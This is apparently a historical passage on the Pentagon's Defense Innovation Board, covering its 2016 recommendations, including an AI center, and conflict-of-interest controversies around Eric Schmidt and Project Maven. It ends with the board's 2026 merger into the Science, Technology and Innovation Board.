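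Of the recommendations, access to source code was the most likely to anger contractors, who had long fought the Pentagon over intellectual property. Medin argued that the government did not need to own the code, only to be able to read it, build it and fix bugs quickly without going back to the original vendor. Schmidt added that without the code, the department could not be sure that anyone had repaired a known flaw. The recommendation covered only systems built specifically for the department, so companies selling it ordinary commercial software had less to fear.

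Members also explained why waivers and simpler procedures might help. Sunstein said that officials applied the purchasing laws more rigidly than the laws required, and Pahlka replied that officials would not use more exemptions until the culture made it safe to take the risk. Speaking about bureaucracy, Grant told the board that Dow Chemical had asked its employees for ways to save energy and reduce waste, set limits on time and cost, and paid small prizes. He said 575 ideas saved the company an average of $110 million a year. Many of the Pentagon's results, however, are harder to measure than Dow's financial savings.

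Schmidt then introduced a twelfth recommendation, for a secure system to store and analyze most of the department's data. He said the military had no central place for its data and that many organizations hid their data, lost it or did not know they had it. The board did not vote on the proposal and was still debating it in April, when Lander and Tyson asked whether a single store would let an enemy steal everything at once.

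### How the AI institute became Recommendation 5

The board's advice on AI changed between the first suggestion and the formal vote. The September notice listed AI last among ten subjects that the board might discuss if it had time. At the October meeting, McQuade presented the board's proposal for an institute to study AI and machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn patterns from data. He wanted the Pentagon to consider uses beyond combat, such as training and managing supplies, and he thought a central hub would make sure the subject got "adequate" attention. He left open whether the hub should be a national laboratory or another kind of institute.

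Carter accepted the goal on 28 October but chose a "virtual center of excellence" over a "brick-and-mortar institution". The center would set ambitious goals and offer incentives to university and company researchers who reached them. DIUx would start with a prize challenge in computer vision and machine learning. Carter's reason was that universities and companies were already making great progress in the field.

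In January the board nevertheless voted for a DoD center that would build expertise across the department. Lander made the main argument, which was that military advantage had once depended on nuclear weapons and would now depend on using huge amounts of data quickly. He said that failing to develop deep AI expertise inside the department would be like having failed to develop nuclear weapons expertise from the 1930s. Tyson agreed and pointed out that the commercial sector had built the machines that beat the best human players at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He thought it would be dangerous for the military to let others get ahead.

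Lander and Schmidt also had a more ordinary reason. On the visits, they had seen many soldiers and airmen spending their time watching things, a task that computers did better and without tiring. Lander said the purpose was to let people do what they were good at, not to cut jobs. Schmidt recalled a military scientist telling him that human watchers made errors, but he could not remember how often. The board could recommend studying the subject without an exact figure, but it would have needed one to show that a particular system would do better.

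The recommendation passed unanimously. The minutes record no discussion of the center's cost or location, or of Carter's virtual alternative. Carter and the board wanted different things. A prize can draw on outside talent quickly and cheaply, but the winners go back to their universities and companies, whereas Lander wanted the department to have its own experts. Marcuse did not mention this difference after the meeting. According to Ferdinando (2017), in *Advisory Board Approves 11 DoD Innovation Recommendations*, he listed a DoD center for AI and machine learning among the three ideas that Carter had formally accepted.

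### What Carter had carried out

When Carter left office on 20 January 2017, work on the three accepted proposals had barely begun. Marcuse said at the time of the January meeting that Carter's staff were working out how to implement them. Federal News Network reported that the department was interviewing people in industry about what the chief innovation officer should do, drafting proposals for innovation tournaments, and trying to schedule a meeting on AI for companies, universities and defense laboratories. Neither report of Marcuse's update mentions the DIUx prize challenge.

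In *Exit Memo*, dated 5 January, Carter (2017) praised DIUx, the Defense Digital Service and Hack the Pentagon but did not mention the board, the chief innovation officer or the AI center. The memo covers eight years of wars, budgets and weapons, so he could easily have left out a ten-month-old board, but the offices he did mention had results to report.

He never appointed a chief innovation officer. FedScoop's *What will happen to the plans for a chief innovation officer* reported that by April the idea had become caught up in a reorganization ordered by Congress, which would give the Pentagon a new under secretary for research and engineering. Marcuse said other parts of the department were already doing much of what the board had wanted the officer to do. He also said the board's work was in "a bit of a pause" while the new secretary, James Mattis, evaluated the recommendations. Schmidt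 disagreed and told reporters he was hearing "full speed ahead".

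## Access, conflicts of interest and the board's later history, 2017 to 2026

### Why Mattis kept the board

Mattis was an unlikely patron for Carter's board. A retired Marine general, he wanted commanders in the field to make their own decisions and suspected that better technology would tempt officials in Washington to make those decisions for them. Bandler, Tsui and Burke (2019), in *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon*, describe how Schmidt tried to win him over. At a private lunch in the Pentagon in June 2017, Schmidt told Mattis that Google's lead over China in AI had shrunk from five years to six months. "Mr. Secretary, they're at your heels," he said, according to three people familiar with the lunch. That August, Mattis visited Amazon and Google and met a group of venture capitalists. He then told his staff to start planning a move to cloud computing, which the board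 had recommended in January.

Competition with China gave the board a purpose that did not depend on Carter. Mattis's former press secretary, Dana White, later said that he had used the members' "unique experience" to help the department adapt to the threat from rival powers. She was responding to an article about favoritism, so she had reason to describe his use of the board favorably, but her account fits what Schmidt was telling Mattis in 2017.

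The lunch also shows a problem with how the board was set up. Schmidt was advising the secretary as an independent expert, yet he judged the danger to the country by how far ahead the company he chaired was. The department spent about $38 billion a year on information technology. Three board members worked directly or indirectly for Google, and two for United Technologies. The charter required members to give advice free of conflicts of interest, but Carter had chosen many of them for their experience at companies like these. Someone who knew enough about cloud computing to advise the Pentagon on it was quite likely to work for a company that sold it.

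Bandler and his colleagues published their investigation, a joint project of Fortune and the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, in August 2019. They interviewed more than three dozen current and former defense officials and technology executives, most of them unnamed, and drew on emails, a memo and an employee's grievance. Schmidt declined to be interviewed. The reporters concluded that technology companies had used the board, together with lobbying and the advocacy of a few billionaires, to open "a backdoor into the Pentagon". Much of the article is about a cloud contract and officials who never sat on the board, and its case against the board itself relies on a few episodes, some better documented than others.

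### Schmidt's access

At first, Schmidt needed the department's chief of staff to approve every stop on every trip. After Mattis arrived, according to three of the reporters' sources, Schmidt asked for carte blanche and got it. Mattis let him and the other members go anywhere and talk to anyone about all but the most secret programs. Three current and former officials called such access unheard-of for an executive or director of a company that sold to the government. The usual limits were meant to prevent bribery and keep one company from gaining an advantage over the others.

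The Pentagon said Schmidt's privileges were "no more and no less" than under Carter. White told the reporters that all members had full access to the department and that Mattis had insisted on it. Her answer confirms that the access was broad, but it does not show whether Mattis had broadened it. The wording of his directive might show this, but Bandler and colleagues do not quote it.

Schmidt eventually visited about 100 bases, according to The New York Times, and some of the visits were useful. At the air operations center in Qatar, officers were spending eight hours at a whiteboard to schedule the tankers that refueled other planes. Schmidt and others at the department worked with the software company Pivotal to get the officers a scheduling program. He would have been less likely to learn about the whiteboard from a briefing in Washington.

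But no other company could attend these meetings. According to a memo by Roma Laster, the board's designated federal officer, Schmidt asked at one of them which company provided the cloud service for a data project. The briefer said it was Amazon, and Schmidt asked whether they had considered other providers. Laster flagged this as a "point of concern" because Schmidt chaired a company that also sold cloud services. It was a normal question for an adviser on software, but the briefer had to answer it to the chairman of a competitor. The reporters do not suggest that anyone changed providers because of it.

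The date of Laster's complaint bears on whether the trouble began under Mattis or Carter. Marcuse, the board's executive director, told The New York Times that she filed it in 2016, while Bandler and his colleagues place the cloud conversation among the trips under Mattis. Marcuse also said that Schmidt had been "scrupulous and diligent" in avoiding conflicts, and Schmidt said he had followed the rules. Marcuse left the board in March 2020 and was working at Google by the time the newspaper published his defense of Schmidt in May. His new job makes him a weaker witness for Schmidt, though it is not evidence that he favored Google while he ran the board's staff.

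Schmidt's travel also cost money. He preferred his own jet and gave other members rides on it, but Pentagon employees may not fly on private planes. At least once, according to a source who knew the board's spending, the department used military aircraft at $25,000 an hour so that the staff could meet him on his tour. The Pentagon said no commercial flights had been available. In December 2016 the department had estimated the board's annual costs at $1.5 million, equal to 60 hours of flying at that rate.

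### Creech and Project Maven

In 2016 Schmidt visited the drone operations center at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. According to three people familiar with the trip, he watched video of a Predator drone following and destroying a truck. The visitors thought the equipment looked like something from the 1970s. One operator complained that he had to use his joystick to switch between systems, turning off one video feed to see another, while flying the drone and tracking a moving target. Elsewhere in the building, dozens of people sat watching feeds from around the world. One of the visitors said image-recognition software could do most of this work faster and more accurately.

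Just over a year later, Google won a $17 million subcontract in Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone video with AI. Bandler and his colleagues write that the software would help identify drone targets. The New York Times reports that the software was meant to pick out objects such as buildings, vehicles and people, and that military officials said Maven was not being used for lethal missions.

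The reporters point out that Google was hired to do the same kind of task Schmidt had seen at Creech. That is a reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence that he arranged the hiring. Software was an obvious way to help a room full of people watching screens, and Google was among the leading companies in image recognition. The article contains no evidence that Schmidt steered the work to his company.

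A person close to the board told the reporters that Schmidt had been unaware of Google's involvement. Schmidt gave The New York Times a somewhat different account the next year. He said he had encouraged the Pentagon to pursue Maven and had testified to Congress about its merits, but had played no part in choosing Google. He also said he had avoided discussions of Maven because of the conflict-of-interest rules, though he would have liked to weigh in. This implies that he knew about Google's role at some point. Both accounts can be true if he found out after Google won the contract. He almost certainly knew by 2018, when more than 3,000 Google employees signed a protest letter and the company announced that it would not renew the contract.

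Schmidt could avoid one conflict of interest by staying out of the choice of contractor. The harder one to avoid came from his urging the Pentagon to pursue the program, because Google was always likely to be one of the companies that could profit from it.

### Laster's objections

Laster had joined the Marines at 17 and served as a military police officer in Somalia in the 1990s. When Mattis issued his travel directive, she asked how to carry it out because she feared it would expose the department to accusations of unfairly favoring some vendors.

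According to her later grievance, Schmidt responded by threatening to go over her head to Mattis. She wrote that her boss told her to stand down and never speak to Schmidt again, explaining that Schmidt "was a billionaire and would never accept pushback, warnings or limits". This is her account, and the article includes no reply from the boss.

The department removed Laster from the board's work in November 2017. She challenged the decision without success, but kept a job at the Pentagon. A former official who knew about her case said the department had removed her "because she insisted on them following the rules". Michael Bayer, who had worked with her as chairman of another Pentagon advisory board, called her a person of "extraordinary character" who wanted the board to do the right thing. One supporter of Silicon Valley called the events a "textbook example of the bureaucracy trying to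 slow down progress".

That last view deserves some weight, because Carter had created the board partly to deal with a bureaucracy that used rules as a reason to do nothing, and the board had recommended more waivers and less paperwork. But the rules Laster was responsible for were also meant to keep private interests from using advisory committees out of public view, and she was asking about private access for a vendor's chairman.

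Her case also exposed a limit of the 2016 design. The charter gave the designated federal officer much control over meetings and agendas, but what worried Laster happened mostly on visits the secretary had authorized. She was also a department employee, so her superiors could replace her if she became inconvenient.

### Bezos and the cloud contract

Laster did win one dispute. Carter had named Bezos to the board in July 2016, but a year later Bezos had still not completed the background check for a security clearance. Several employees nevertheless arranged for Mattis to swear him in at Amazon's headquarters in Seattle. On 8 August 2017 Laster warned Mattis's chief of staff that the check was incomplete and added that secretaries of defense did not hold swearing-in events. Senior officials worried that the ceremony would look like a special favor to a man President Trump disliked because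 he owned *The Washington Post*. They canceled it a few hours before it was due to start, and Bezos never joined the board.

Bandler and his colleagues based this account on interviews with six people. Amazon replied that it had been told Bezos did not need a clearance and that it had provided everything requested. Elissa Smith, a Pentagon spokesperson, told GeekWire that Bezos's choice about a clearance was a personal matter. She also said that he had not been nominated to the board "for a variety of reasons". That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own July 2016 list, unless she meant that he had never been more than a prospective member.

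Mattis met Bezos in Seattle and talked with him for about an hour, mostly about leadership and military history. Amazon executives then argued for moving the department's computing from its 2,215 data centers to Amazon's cloud. In January 2018 the two men had dinner in Washington with Amazon's top government-sales executive. The Pentagon was then finishing the draft specifications for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon said the dinner had nothing to do with the contract, and the Pentagon said its leaders were expected to engage with industry. Bezos had this access without a seat on the board, which weakens the idea that companies relied on the board to reach the department's leaders.

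The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020) did not substantiate the allegations of misconduct against Mattis or Sally Donnelly, the adviser who had organized the dinner, but it did substantiate allegations against two other officials. Senator Charles Grassley faulted the report in a letter to the inspector general's office, published on his website. The investigators were examining a contract, so their findings don't establish whether Schmidt acted properly on the board. Google had dropped out of the bidding before the department chose Microsoft over Amazon in October 2019.

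### The AI principles and the change of members

During these disputes, the board produced its best-known advice, a set of ethical principles for the military's use of AI that it proposed in 2019. Under the principles, people should remain responsible for AI systems, and the systems should be equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, which included having a way to switch them off if they behaved in unintended ways. The department adopted the principles in 2020. Its AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention them, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). The strategy gives officials 180 days to add language allowing "any lawful use" to contracts for AI services. A former senior defense official told the publication that such policies mattered less than the standards for testing software before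 military use. The Pentagon had cut the office overseeing those tests by about half, although the same official thought the armed services could manage without it.

Schmidt left Alphabet's board in June 2019 but still held $5.3 billion of its shares in 2020. A month after leaving, while still chairing the Defense Innovation Board, he invested in Rebellion Defense, a startup that analyzed drone video. The investment created a second possible conflict of interest, in addition to his Alphabet shares. Rebellion's chief executive was Chris Lynch, the former head of the Defense Digital Service, and Schmidt later joined the company's board. Schmidt said he did not urge the Defense Department to buy from Rebellion, and Lynch said Schmidt advised the company only on hiring and growth. Schmidt stepped down as chair of the Defense Innovation Board in September 2020.

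In its final weeks, the first Trump administration put political allies on several Pentagon advisory boards. Early in 2021 the new defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, dismissed members across the boards, including the Defense Innovation Board's remaining members, and ordered a review. The department brought the board back in 2022 under Michael Bloomberg, the media executive and former mayor of New York.

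The restarted board recommended a bigger budget and more infrastructure for the Defense Innovation Unit, formerly DIUx, so that the unit could help unconventional companies grow (Albon, 2025, *Trump's Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says*). Schmidt's board had voted for more investment in the same office eight years earlier.

### The merger of 2026

On 29 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, whose department had called itself the Department of War since 2025, ordered the board to merge with the Defense Science Board. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) presents the merger as an end to "indecisive overlapping groups". The merged board is supposed to combine the two kinds of expertise that Carter cited in 2016 to justify separate boards.

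Its charter, filed on 25 February and published by the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, keeps much of the 2016 legal framework, including the two-year life. It differs mostly in who controls the board.

| | Charter of April 2016 | Charter of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to | Secretary and deputy secretary, directly | Secretary or deputy secretary, through the under secretary for research and engineering |
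| Subjects | Broad duties covering organization, business methods and technology | Specific written tasks from the secretary, deputy secretary or under secretary |
| Who can authorize subcommittees | Secretary or deputy secretary | The same two officials or the under secretary |
| Maximum membership | 15 | 40 |
| Estimated annual operating cost | $600,000 | About $7.1 million |
| Estimated staff | One full-time employee | Three full-time employees |
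| Expected meetings | Four a year | Four a year |

The under secretary for research and engineering, a post Congress was still creating in 2017, now supports the board, can give it tasks, reviews candidates for membership and passes its advice upward. Carter's board could criticize the department's research and engineering offices directly to the secretary. The new board can still criticize those offices, but it needs a written task that covers the subject, and its advice reaches the secretary through the under secretary who runs them.

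A permanent subcommittee on national security innovation is the part of the new board closest to Carter's idea. It studies how companies manage people, make decisions and bring new products into wide use. It can have up to 15 members, the original size of the Defense Innovation Board. But it may send its advice only to the full board, so its ideas must pass through two more layers before the secretary sees them.

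The 2026 charter addresses conflicts of interest by barring the board from advising on individual purchases and from taking on work that would involve members substantially in procurement. These rules would stop a member from helping to choose a cloud provider, but they would do less to prevent a question like the one Schmidt asked the briefer, or a member's recommendation of a whole class of technology that his company sells.

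The membership has moved back toward people who know defense. The first chair, Milan Nikolich, is a former Pentagon research official who kept his job as a senior researcher at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, according to the laboratory. The board began with 18 members and grew to 33 after a second round of appointments in May. The Department of War list gives retired military ranks for eight of them, whereas McRaven was the only retired officer among the 15 people Carter named. A former senior defense official complained to Washington Technology that the initial board was all white and mostly male, and said this would hurt its public credibility.

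When the Pentagon announced the merger, it did not say whether the new board would meet in public, as the Defense Innovation Board had, or in private, like the Defense Science Board. The first meetings scheduled were private. A Federal Register notice closed a three-day meeting in May, and the Federal Register's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) closed another, planned for 14 to 16 July, on the ground that classified material would come up throughout the discussions. Members of the public could submit written statements but not attend. In July, the board was due to discuss a question from Congress about the legal status of a missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and vote on its findings on the last day. The board also had an assignment on how the department delivers software.
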